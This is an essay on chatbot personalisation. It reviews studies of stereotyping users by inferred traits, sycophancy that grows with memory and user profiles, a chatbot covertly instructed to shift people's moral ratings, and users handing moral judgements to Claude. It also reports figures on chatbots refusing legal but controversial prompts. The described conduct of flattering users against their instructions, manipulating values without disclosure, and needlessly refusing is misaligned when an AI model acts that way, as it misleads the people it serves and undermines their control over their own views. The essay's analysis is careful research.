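Most people won't know when their instructions have failed. When prompts failed in the Delft experiment, the assistant still wrote fluent, sensible answers, but they favoured the other value. The user with the job offer can check by asking the original question again in a new conversation, with the same instruction, and comparing the answer with the advice they have reached after forty messages. If the new answer favours staying but the advice in the old conversation has moved towards leaving, they can consider whether anything they have told the model since the start justifies the change.

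## Pigeonholing: treating a user as a type

Pigeonholing is a failure in which a personalised chatbot fits a user into one of a few types and gives the advice it would give anybody of that type. The answers vary between users, but they depend on how the product classifies each user rather than on the user's own instructions. This differs from a fading instruction, which leaves the user with the advice the model would give anybody.

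### Forced choice, group inference and narrowing

A short menu makes users pick the option closest to what they want. Someone who wants blunt but very patient criticism has to choose Candid or Friendly from ChatGPT's menu, and neither quite fits. This is the mildest form of pigeonholing, because users can see all the options, change their choice and add what is missing in the instructions box.

In group inference, the chatbot takes a name, a job or a turn of phrase as a sign that the user belongs to a group, then answers as it would for that group. ChatGPT seems to have done this when it recommended border barriers to the user with Republican custom instructions, even though those instructions did not mention immigration.

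Narrowing happens when a user's past choices reduce what the product offers later. Suppose someone asks for crime novels three times, and the chatbot starts recommending mostly crime novels. Because they choose from those recommendations, their next choices look like further evidence that they like only crime novels. The type is based on their own history, so narrowing doesn't depend on their belonging to any group.

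These problems need different remedies, because a longer menu would help with a forced choice but not with a chatbot that has classified a user as conservative without telling her.

A chatbot that gives a user a narrow set of answers may be following her instructions rather than pigeonholing her. Suppose a vegetarian never sees a recipe with meat in it. If she wrote "only suggest recipes I can eat", the chatbot is doing what she asked, and adding meat dishes for variety would annoy her. If she only asked for two lentil dishes and the chatbot inferred that she never wants meat, it has narrowed her options without being told to. And if she asks how to roast lamb for her father's birthday and gets a recipe for nut roast, the chatbot is responding to her type rather than her request, even though she is a vegetarian.

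The same distinction applies when a chatbot gives a believer only her church's official view. The Catholic daughter with the dying father asked for advice based on Catholic teaching, so giving her that teaching respects her choice. Another woman might mention Sunday Mass while asking about contraception. She hasn't asked for the official view, and many Catholics disagree with it, so a chatbot that gives her only that view pigeonholes her based on her religion. It could pigeonhole the daughter too, if it presents a single official line on a hard case where Catholic thinkers disagree.

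Pigeonholing also differs from sycophancy because it doesn't require the user to express an opinion that the chatbot can agree with. Personalisation features often increase sycophancy over long conversations, according to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*.

### A user's job and a model's moral ratings

Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, tested whether a model's moral judgements depend on who seems to be asking. They sent scripted messages to two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first message gave the user one of 20 jobs, such as physician, judge, payday lender or casino pit boss. The next three discussed how the user reasons at work, without expressing a moral view. The fifth asked for a quick rating, from 0 to 100, of how wrong one of ten acts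 seemed, such as cheating, breaking a promise or killing. They ran each combination of model, job and act 30 times, for a total of 12,000 conversations.

The job made a statistically significant difference to the ratings of every act in both models. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law differed by 36.2 points between the jobs with the harshest and most lenient ratings, and its average for depriving someone of pleasure differed by 36.8 points. Gemini's widest gap was 21.7 points, for breaking the law. Its ratings for killing had little room to differ because they averaged 99.5.

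The ratings often shifted in ways that suited the user's job. Debt collectors and repossession agents tended to get harsh ratings of lawbreaking, while the community organiser got much milder ones, especially from GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini rated cheating most harshly for the casino pit boss. For some users, including the judge, it rated breaking the law as worse than killing.

A debt collector might privately think that many laws are unjust, and this one never said otherwise. The model assumed a moral outlook based on the job. OpenAI's rules require an explicit instruction to change a default such as objectivity, and nobody gave one.

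The study doesn't show which users got the model's ordinary view, because Fourie and colleagues had no version of the conversation that left out the user's job. In trial runs, even a generic opening led the models to attribute some profession to the user. The researchers also accept that different wording in the opening messages would have produced different ratings, so the wording may explain part of any particular gap. The ratings were also only numbers, whereas someone who asks whether to break an unfair law would normally get reasons too, and those reasons might be the same for everybody.

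Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* reports that a user's identity also affects how safe a model's answers are and how well it performs on ordinary tasks.

### How much depends on the cue

Few people open a conversation by naming their job and then discuss it for several messages. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways a model might learn a user's age, gender or ethnicity. The six were a name or a plain statement, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and chat histories from real people or written by a model. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, 1,666 questions on matters such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to expect and who was in the wrong in a quarrel.

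The researchers looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and trait. They found significant differences in only one when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was a real chat history, and in 20 when it was a direct statement by the user, such as "I am" followed by a gender.

The type a model assigns to a user can therefore depend on how it learned about them. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age. On two of the tasks, the difference between Black and White users reversed when the cue was an explicit statement rather than a chat history. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may take a statement like "I'm 60" as a request to consider age, which it would be in many conversations.

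Most answers changed little, however, and results under the different cues were strongly correlated (0.91 to 0.96). The study also collected more than ten million answers, so even quite small differences could be statistically significant.

Chatbots tailored their answers by group even less in real accounts. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 800 Americans, half Black and half White, to paste 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts in April and May 2025. Most differences by race or gender were not statistically significant, but both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods.

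The researchers then tried a common laboratory method, adding "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films. GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of the time for a White user. But only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, 200 of whom were Black, got that recommendation.

The moral ratings study used a strong cue, so ordinary users may see much smaller shifts than its 36 points. But ChatGPT can now draw on far more of a person's history than it could in spring 2025, so the results from real accounts may understate what it does today.

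### The options a profile removes

Pigeonholing can also affect which suggestions a user sees. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a user profile, excerpts from past conversations, both, or neither. Each profile had ten details, such as age, job, health and mood. They took some profiles from Reddit posts and invented the rest, along with all the conversations.

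They report average degradation of 45.9% for irrelevant personalisation, 41.7% for preference narrowing and 61.7% for sycophancy. These figures are drops in points on three scores that run from 0 to 100, not shares of answers that went wrong. Each compares answers given with no user information to answers given with both a profile and memory.

The score for narrowing is a simple fraction:

useful options recalled = useful options in the answer ÷ all options useful to that user

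To find the bottom number, the researchers pooled the answers that models gave to 50 different users on each of 100 advice questions. Another model then marked which pooled options would be useful to each user. People agreed with about 84% of a sample of these judgements.

| What the model knew about the user | Useful options in the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.3% |
| Past conversations | 55.0% |
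| A profile | 43.5% |
| Both | 39.6% |

When chatbots had both a profile and memory, users lost about half of the useful options they would otherwise have seen. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, though. With both, Claude Haiku 4.5 offered 30.6% of the useful options in the main results but 62.5% in a separate check.

Wang, Wu and colleagues looked more closely at a question about ways to earn extra income. Users aged 22 or under tended to get online surveys and small digital tasks, while women got suggestions such as selling crafts and freelance photography. Users in poor health missed out on better-paid options such as consulting. This was only one question. Some differences would have appeared by chance, since 42 kinds of suggestion were compared across many traits, but the pattern resembles the advice a prejudiced careers adviser might give.

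The researchers call this "preference narrowing", but much of it is group inference, since a profile removed more options than past conversations did. They also compared single answers with and without a history, whereas a fuller test would follow users for months and check whether their earlier choices limited what they saw later.

Some pigeonholing is easy to spot. When a retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained it correctly, then compared GDP to the crime statistics that measure a city's safety. The researchers removed most asides like this by having the model first consider whether it needed the user's details, which raised its score for avoiding irrelevant personal references from 15.6 to 91.0. Its share of useful options rose much less, from 30.6% to 38.9%. A user can notice a pointless reference to their old job, but can't tell from the answer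 alone that it left out an option such as consulting.

People who rated the answers for usefulness hardly noticed the loss either. On a five-point scale, they gave the generic answers an average of 4.6 and the answers based on a profile and memory 4.3. Perhaps a shorter list that suits the user is nearly as good as a long one, or perhaps the raters, like users, could not tell that suggestions were missing because they had never seen them.

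### What happens when models play people

Other studies of stereotyping have models play people instead of advising them. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 1,144 people with 26 traits each, including age, politics, hobbies and social class, and had eight models answer questions as each of them. They then compared the models' answers on a personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 real Americans.

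They found what they call persona collapse, in which characters who should differ end up giving similar answers. One of their measures, coverage, is the share of real participants whose pattern of answers was close to that of at least one simulated person. Coverage ranged from 6% to 80% across models. The answers from the model with the lowest coverage varied a great deal, but not in the ways that people's answers do. Another model, trained for role-play, chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers. The introductions the models wrote for their characters mentioned gender in 89% of cases but social class in only 23%.

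The collapse depended on the task, since the role-play model that kept choosing the middle option on another task gave the widest range of answers to 131 moral scenarios. The characters' politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral answers, so the models were not simply sorting characters into political camps.

Describing characters in more detail can make a model's representations of them less distinct. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (June 2026), Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues first described characters only by age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. At each step, they measured the average distance between the model's internal representations of different characters. In a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, this distance fell 59%, from 14.38 to 5.90.

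The extra detail did not help with predictions either. When the researchers used simulated audiences to predict which company posts would do well on social media, audiences described only by age and gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for audiences based on detailed customer profiles written by experts. The models also often gave similar answers when playing groups that disagreed strongly in real surveys.

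Neither study shows that chatbots treat their users as types. A chatbot that plays every pensioner the same way might still give a particular pensioner good advice. Simulated people have to vary as real people do to be convincing, but good advice is often the same for everyone. The deadline for a tax return, for example, doesn't depend on the user's hobbies, and most of the 26 traits are irrelevant to most questions. Xiao and colleagues also didn't test any general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

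The studies give a reason to doubt that a longer profile will protect users from pigeonholing. A model that loses the detail in a rich description when imitating someone may also lose it when advising them. Researchers could test this by giving models detailed profiles and checking whether their advice reflects unusual but relevant facts as well as obvious ones. For example, a 70-year-old who runs marathons should get different advice about knee pain from one who rarely leaves the house.

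### The double bind

Users can avoid some pigeonholing by turning personalisation off, but generic answers suit some people better than others. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues also surveyed 1,200 Americans about when they would want a chatbot to tailor its answers using information it had or had inferred about them. Black participants wanted it to consider race for 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White participants. Women wanted it to consider gender for 23.0% of questions, compared with 19.9% for men. The groups that wanted more tailoring were also more worried about stereotypes.

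| Worry, from 0 to 10 | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are too generic | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Answers based on stereotypes | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

The researchers call this a double bind. A Black user risks getting answers meant for a stereotype when personalisation is on, and gets answers meant for a default user when it is off. The researchers describe that default user as often a young, educated White man. This is also a type, so a user who turns personalisation off can still be pigeonholed.

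Users can get generic answers even on topics where they want tailored ones. *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants asked for tailoring most often on food. Yet when 387 users asked ChatGPT to recommend five cuisines, 378 got both Italian and Mexican, while only four got Ethiopian.

Dating app recommendations show that a chatbot can give generic answers to users who might want tailored ones while also giving tailored answers to the wrong users. ChatGPT recommended an app aimed at queer people to only 14 of the 77 queer users in the study. It also recommended Grindr, which mainly serves queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men.

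But the differences in what people want are modest. For more than four-fifths of the questions, Black participants did not want race considered, and individuals within each group disagreed. A company that tailored every response to race because of this survey would be pigeonholing people.

### When a category becomes a pigeonhole

Nobody can give advice without using categories. A doctor assessing chest pain needs to know the patient's age, and a librarian can offer picture books to a five-year-old without insulting the child. When a chatbot knows little about someone, its best guess may be what is true of similar people. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues themselves accept that stereotypes can sometimes be useful shortcuts.

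This is a good defence of categories that improve the answer, but many categories don't. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied personalisation using 550 conversations with real people. In the last stage, they gave five models only the facts about a user that most human judges had considered relevant. Even then, raters found 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones, according to a summary by the Language Interaction Lab (2026).

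A chatbot can usefully start from a category if it relies more on better information when it has some, as the doctor starts from the patient's age, then pays more attention to the heart trace. It pigeonholes a user when it gives the category more weight than what the person has actually said, as with the vegetarian who asked for roast lamb. It also pigeonholes a user when it uses the category to settle a question that has little to do with it. Being a debt collector is relevant to a question about collecting debts, but it has almost no bearing on how wrong it is to break the law.

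Users also need a way to find out about the category and correct it, which they often lack. In the 2025 study, 68% of active ChatGPT users did not know that it kept a list of memories about them. Asking the chatbot what it knows is unreliable. ChatGPT told 39% of users who had put their name in its custom instructions that it did not know their name. Users could ask the same question in a temporary chat, which ignores memory, and compare the suggestions, but they would have to suspect a problem before they thought of doing this.

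A chatbot should be more cautious when guessing a user's values than when guessing their taste. If it guesses wrong about haircuts, the user loses a minute and can see the mistake, but a wrong guess about religion or politics can change which considerations the advice rests on while the answer still looks sensible. When the woman who mentioned Mass asks about contraception, the chatbot could ask whether she wants Catholic teaching taken into account. She could answer in a few seconds, and the choice of values would stay with her.

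## Why agreeing with the user is different from being controlled by the user

A chatbot that guesses a user's values correctly and agrees with them avoids pigeonholing that user, but it is not necessarily under the user's control. It can repeat an opinion without acting on it, and the two can also end up agreeing because the user changed their mind. So a chatbot that sounds like a socialist to a socialist and like a libertarian to a libertarian may not have adopted either user's values, and the company may still be imposing its own.

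### Obeying, mirroring and serving

Suppose a woman is about to send her first novel to literary agents. She writes in her chatbot's custom instructions, "Criticise my writing honestly, even if it hurts." She pastes in the opening chapter and mentions that she loves it. The chatbot calls the chapter gripping, even though nothing happens in it for eleven pages.

The chatbot mirrored the user, meaning that it copied her opinion. If it had obeyed her instruction, it would have told her that the chapter was slow. It could also have served her considered goal of finding an agent, perhaps by suggesting that she start the book at chapter two. Obeying and serving would have led to much the same answer here, the opposite of the one she got.

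Obeying and serving can also conflict. If she writes late one night, "Just tell me it's good", an obedient model will praise the chapter, which won't improve her chances with agents. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) includes 250 scenarios of this kind, written to test models. Each sets a long-term goal against an immediate preference, such as a user who wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts. But serving the goal gives the user control only if she chose that goal. A model that decided she would be happier giving up on agents would be acting on its own idea of what is good for her.

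Mirroring is harder to fault when a question has no correct answer. In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues ask whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic in such cases. If the novelist thinks that love stories should end badly and the chatbot agrees, it hasn't misled her, but it hasn't necessarily adopted her view either. If she later drafted a wedding for the last chapter and the chatbot objected, that would show it had.

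### Praise for someone who wants criticism

The novelist's instruction would probably help, though not enough. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had GPT-5.4-mini comment on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a remark that the user really liked the piece. Without special instructions, the model was more positive after the remark in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. The figure would have been about 50% if the remark had made no difference. A system prompt telling the model to judge claims on their merits and not defer to the user reduced the figure to 65.2%, removing about two-thirds of the bias.

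One explanation for the rest is that training rewards what people like to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. Naveed and Fain also had 200 people each discuss questions such as the four-day week with one version of their chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated the ordinary version 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, and the objective version 3.76 and 3.73. However, these participants hadn't asked for a frank chatbot, and the prompt may have made the objective version colder as well as franker.

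Frank feedback did not clearly produce better work either. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails using a chatbot's feedback, and the quality of the final versions did not differ detectably between the objective chatbot and the others. But one of the emails was a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and feedback has less room to improve an email like that than a longer piece of writing, such as a novel.

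People's taste for agreement is probably only part of the cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements about which of two or more answers is better. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

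The same researchers found another possible cause in the instructions that companies give to automated graders. They had a model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 values they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. For every value, the model wrongly agreed with users more often than when trained on criteria for the opposite value, by about 3 points on average. Training a model to be kind may therefore also make it somewhat more sycophantic, as happened when the Oxford researchers trained models to be warm.

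### Two weeks of conversation

Personalisation can make the problem worse. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 American college students to use GPT 4.1 Mini as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without the students' chat histories.

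The conflicts were adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each post chosen, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its classifications matched the majority view of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with past conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
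|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

The memory profile was only a summary of the conversations, yet in three models it had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. The prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference. Jain and colleagues built the profiles themselves, so the memory in ChatGPT or Claude may have a different effect.

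This extra agreement seems to have had little to do with the students' values. Models were not significantly more agreeable towards students whose personalities they had inferred more accurately. Three models also became more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, when the researchers replaced the student's history with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks. The student had not taken part in those conversations, so the models could not have adopted the student's values from them.

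In the test of political mirroring, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten subjects, including immigration and taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Here, by contrast, having a student's history made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it had inferred nothing.

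That is closer to adopting a user's values, because it depends on what the user thinks. But the prompt asked for a policy the government could adopt, not one the student would like, so nobody had requested the slant.

Later evidence suggests that agreement depends on the user more than the students' results imply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users. Most of the messages contained claims that a good answer would question. As in Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests, information about the user increased sycophancy. A short profile of the user raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement.

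Personalisation doesn't always make models defer to the user. In Kelley and Riedl's tests of nine models, adding a description of the user made the models more emotionally validating. It also made them more likely to challenge the user's framing of a problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that memory can also carry an old opinion into a new task without the user repeating it. If the novelist complained in March that editors ruin books, the chatbot may go easy on her chapter in October. She might do better to ask for criticism again when she pastes the chapter in. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from people who seemed open to it.

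### When the user is the one who moves

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly.

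After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act, under secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

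| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People moved toward the chatbot's position and had not moved back two weeks later, but their views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently. They found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the influence. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice that a chatbot is persuading them and still like it.

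The reported effect sizes are very large. Cohen's d, which compares a change with how much people vary, ranges from 0.74 to 1.58 just after the conversation and from 1.04 to 2.07 at the follow-up. These figures are probably a mistake. They fit the paper's averages and p-values if they are actually the standard deviations of people's changes, in which case d would be about 0.5 to 0.8 at both times, a moderate effect. The paper's tests also found no significant change in the ratings between the end of the conversation and the follow-up.

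The study's design also leaves some doubt about the cause. The chatbot always pushed ratings away from the nearer end of the scale, and thinking for five minutes about an act such as a manager's favouritism might make people's ratings less extreme without any persuasion. The neutral conversations can't rule this out because they weren't about the acts. By the follow-up, high ratings had also fallen for acts the chatbot never discussed. So the study shows that people's ratings changed, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot's arguments caused the change.

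### Asking the chatbot to judge

Some users let a chatbot make moral judgements for them even when it has no instructions to persuade them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it during one week in December 2025. One of their categories, "value judgment distortion potential", covers users who delegate moral judgements to the AI. In a moderate case, someone might regularly ask Claude whether they are a good person, while in a severe case they might write that they trust only its ethical guidance.

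Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, puts the rate of severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate cases at 1 in 210 and mild ones at 1 in 70. These rates are low, but 100 million conversations a day, the number Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would include nearly 48,000 severe cases. Many of the moderate and severe cases were about people in the user's life. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, Claude called the partner toxic or told them to leave, and the users rarely pushed back.

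The researchers measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. In the 1.5 million conversations, they found no clear case of a user adopting a judgement that conflicted with their own values. But a single conversation would seldom reveal such a case, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't necessarily return to the conversation to say so.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have adopted Claude's value judgements or acted on its scripts. However, the researchers identified many of those cases from users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. Users who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to have acted on them, still rated their conversations favourably. People who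 rate conversations may also not be typical users, and these users might have liked a more cautious answer just as much.

Anthropic emphasises that these users gave up their judgement voluntarily. Claude was doing what they asked when it told them what to think of a partner. But if a user asks for a verdict and accepts it, Claude's values determine the answer, and Anthropic trained Claude.

### Whose preference it is

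A match between what a user wants and what a chatbot recommends is weak evidence of control unless we know how the match came about, because the chatbot may have influenced what the user wants. Similarly, a hotel guest who sets the thermostat to 18 degrees and gets 18 degrees seems to be in charge of the heating, but less so if the hotel has spent the week sending them leaflets on the health benefits of a cold bedroom.

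Training could encourage this kind of influence even if nobody intends it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that the usual methods treat people's preferences as fixed, and argues that common ways of training AI may reward a system for changing them. After six months of praise, the novelist might come to enjoy it and delete her instruction about honest criticism. The chatbot would be giving her what she asked for, but its own praise would have helped lead her to ask for it.

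Other people always shape our values. A severe English teacher may have taught a novelist to value harsh criticism, but nobody would say that the teacher controls the novelist. If outside influence were enough to remove control, nobody would control anything. So a chatbot's influence on a user doesn't by itself show that the user has lost control.

Sharma and colleagues base the distinction on authenticity, meaning whether a judgement reflects the person's own values. They accept that relying on a doctor can be healthy if the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own interest. But authenticity is hard to check when a person's values are changing. According to the 2024 paper, there is probably no definitive answer to which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Regret is also an unreliable guide, because people whom a chatbot has thoroughly convinced see nothing to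 regret.

How the influence worked is a more useful question. The teacher openly wanted better essays, while the Hong Kong chatbot had instructions to act as a neutral coach and never reveal which way it was pushing. The chatbot gave reasons, some of them sensible, but chose them to move the rating in one direction. The teacher also competed for influence with parents, friends and other teachers, whereas someone who discusses their marriage only with a chatbot, every night, may hear no other view.

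Openness helps, but it may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not its effect on them. Users also need to be able to resist that influence, for instance by asking the chatbot for a serious argument for the other side and getting one.

The novelist could write down what she wants from feedback before she starts, and also show the chapter to a few human readers. If she considers their criticisms and decides she prefers encouragement while drafting, she has changed her mind in an ordinary way. But if she has heard only from the chatbot, and would be dismayed to learn that it praised the chapter because she had said she loved it, she has lost some control over the advice she gets, even though the chatbot always agreed with her.

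## Arguments over how much users should be allowed to change

If months of praise from a chatbot can change what a user wants, granting every request for a new setting might not give users more control. Companies use reasoning like this to defend limits on customisation, and some users call those limits paternalistic. People in this dispute often fail to separate whether a chatbot needs limits from whether the company selling it should set them.

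### The case for wide control

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his 84-year-old mother into a care home or give up his job to look after her himself. Some families would expect a son to look after her, while others would be horrified to see him throw away his career. The argument for letting him choose the values behind the advice rests on three claims: people reasonably disagree about values, a single default favours some values over others, and the person affected is best placed to choose.

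There is good evidence that people disagree about how a chatbot should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people across 75 countries to a survey question that began, "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave." Participants had two to five sentences to describe the traits they wanted and anything they didn't want. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and no other request appeared in more than a quarter.

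Among people who asked for truth, some wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted to hear every side so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted the model to ignore political correctness. Of the 162 people who mentioned safety guardrails, 65% were in favour, 23% were against and 11% had mixed feelings.

Some of this may only be a difference in emphasis. The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who used theirs to ask for politeness may care just as much about truth. Some disagreements are also unreasonable. In one conversation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and treated the correct answers as propaganda. A chatbot can respect that user's values without changing its account of the evidence. Reasonable disagreement is therefore a reason to let the man decide how to weigh duty against independence, but not to let users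 decide what is true.

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues complained of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers were training models on the judgements of a few paid raters, mostly in the United States. In one project, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80%. Those projects are old now, but hiring more raters wouldn't solve the problem if a company still averaged their judgements into one default.

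A company could reply that there are fair ways to choose a default. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes asking people on each side of an issue whether an answer represents their view fairly, then picking the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Partisans might prefer such a default. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the political scientist Andy Hall describes research in which Democrats leaned towards left-wing answers and Republicans towards right-wing ones, but both liked neutral answers best.

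This objection is strong when a user wants to understand a debate. It is weaker for the man with the elderly mother, who has already heard both sides from his relatives and wants a recommendation. A chatbot that gives him one has to weigh his duty to her against his own life, and no weighting will seem fair to everyone.

The man also knows his mother, his finances and his conscience far better than OpenAI does, which is the main reason to let him choose. But people are often bad at describing the help they want. When Wang and colleagues asked survey participants to write instructions about when a chatbot should personalise its answers, one wrote, "Personalize where a unique response is required". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations and found two in which the user picked the answer with the most factual mistakes. Teng and colleagues shifted people's moral ratings with a five-minute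 chat, so the values a user types in may partly come from a chatbot they used earlier.

Users can choose badly, but a company would not necessarily choose better for them, except where it knows something they don't, such as how often its model gets medical facts wrong. A bigger difficulty for the argument is that the man's mother is also affected, since she would be the one living in the care home.

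### The case for bounds

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, which develops their 2023 paper, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) give the fullest list of the risks of personalised models. They also set out the benefits and point out that the two are often closely connected.

| Benefit | Related risk |
|---|---|
| More useful answers | Dependence on the model |
| Respect for the user's values | Reinforcement of the user's biases |
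| More control over the model | Profiling that puts people into categories without their consent |
| Empathy and companionship | Treating the model as human, and unhealthy attachment |
| Representation of more worldviews | Polarisation into echo chambers |
| Wider participation in shaping models | Malicious use, such as fraud or disinformation |

Kirk and colleagues drew up the list from earlier research on language models, social media and recommendation systems. They did not estimate how likely or how serious each risk is, so the list can't be used to determine whether the benefits of any particular limit outweigh its drawbacks.

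Harm to other people is the most widely accepted reason for limiting how much users can change a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues imagine someone adapting a model to write misogynistic comments and posting them online, where the women who read them have no say over the model's settings.

The executive director of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, objects that the harm comes from how people use a tool. *People want AI regulation*, published by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, sets out the argument that the law should punish fraud and harassment and that chatbots should remain free to discuss controversial subjects. In 2024 The Future of Free Speech gave six chatbots 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics, and they refused more than 40%. A year later they refused about 25%.

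Punishment after the event is little use against a biological weapon, so the objection to limits fails for the gravest harms. It is much stronger against limits on opinions. An effect on someone else isn't enough to justify a limit, because nearly all family advice affects someone else, including anything a chatbot might say about the man's mother.

Companies also worry about how customisation affects users. In 2023, OpenAI warned of both misuse and "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". In a 2025 essay, Simo imagined being able to edit a husband's traits and wrote, "I might think about making him always agree with me". Simo thought this would be a bad idea because the best people in our lives also challenge us. A reader replied below the essay, "I look for consistency in my tools, pushback in humans."

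The reader has a point, since a chatbot doesn't have to act as a spouse. Some evidence also counts against the prediction that a chatbot will harden our views if it has information about them. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports a Financial Times analysis in which chatbots discussed 61 political topics with simulated users. On average, the chatbots moved hardline partisans on both sides away from extreme beliefs, even when they had information about the user's leanings. However, the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on thousands of people's responses, concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media does.

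The Financial Times result comes from simulations in which the chatbots operated within the companies' existing limits. It suggests that a chatbot can know a user's politics without reinforcing them, but it doesn't show what would happen if users could switch off disagreement. A limit on changing values would also stop people from asking for more disagreement. The novelist who wanted harsh criticism, for example, was using customisation to protect herself from flattery.

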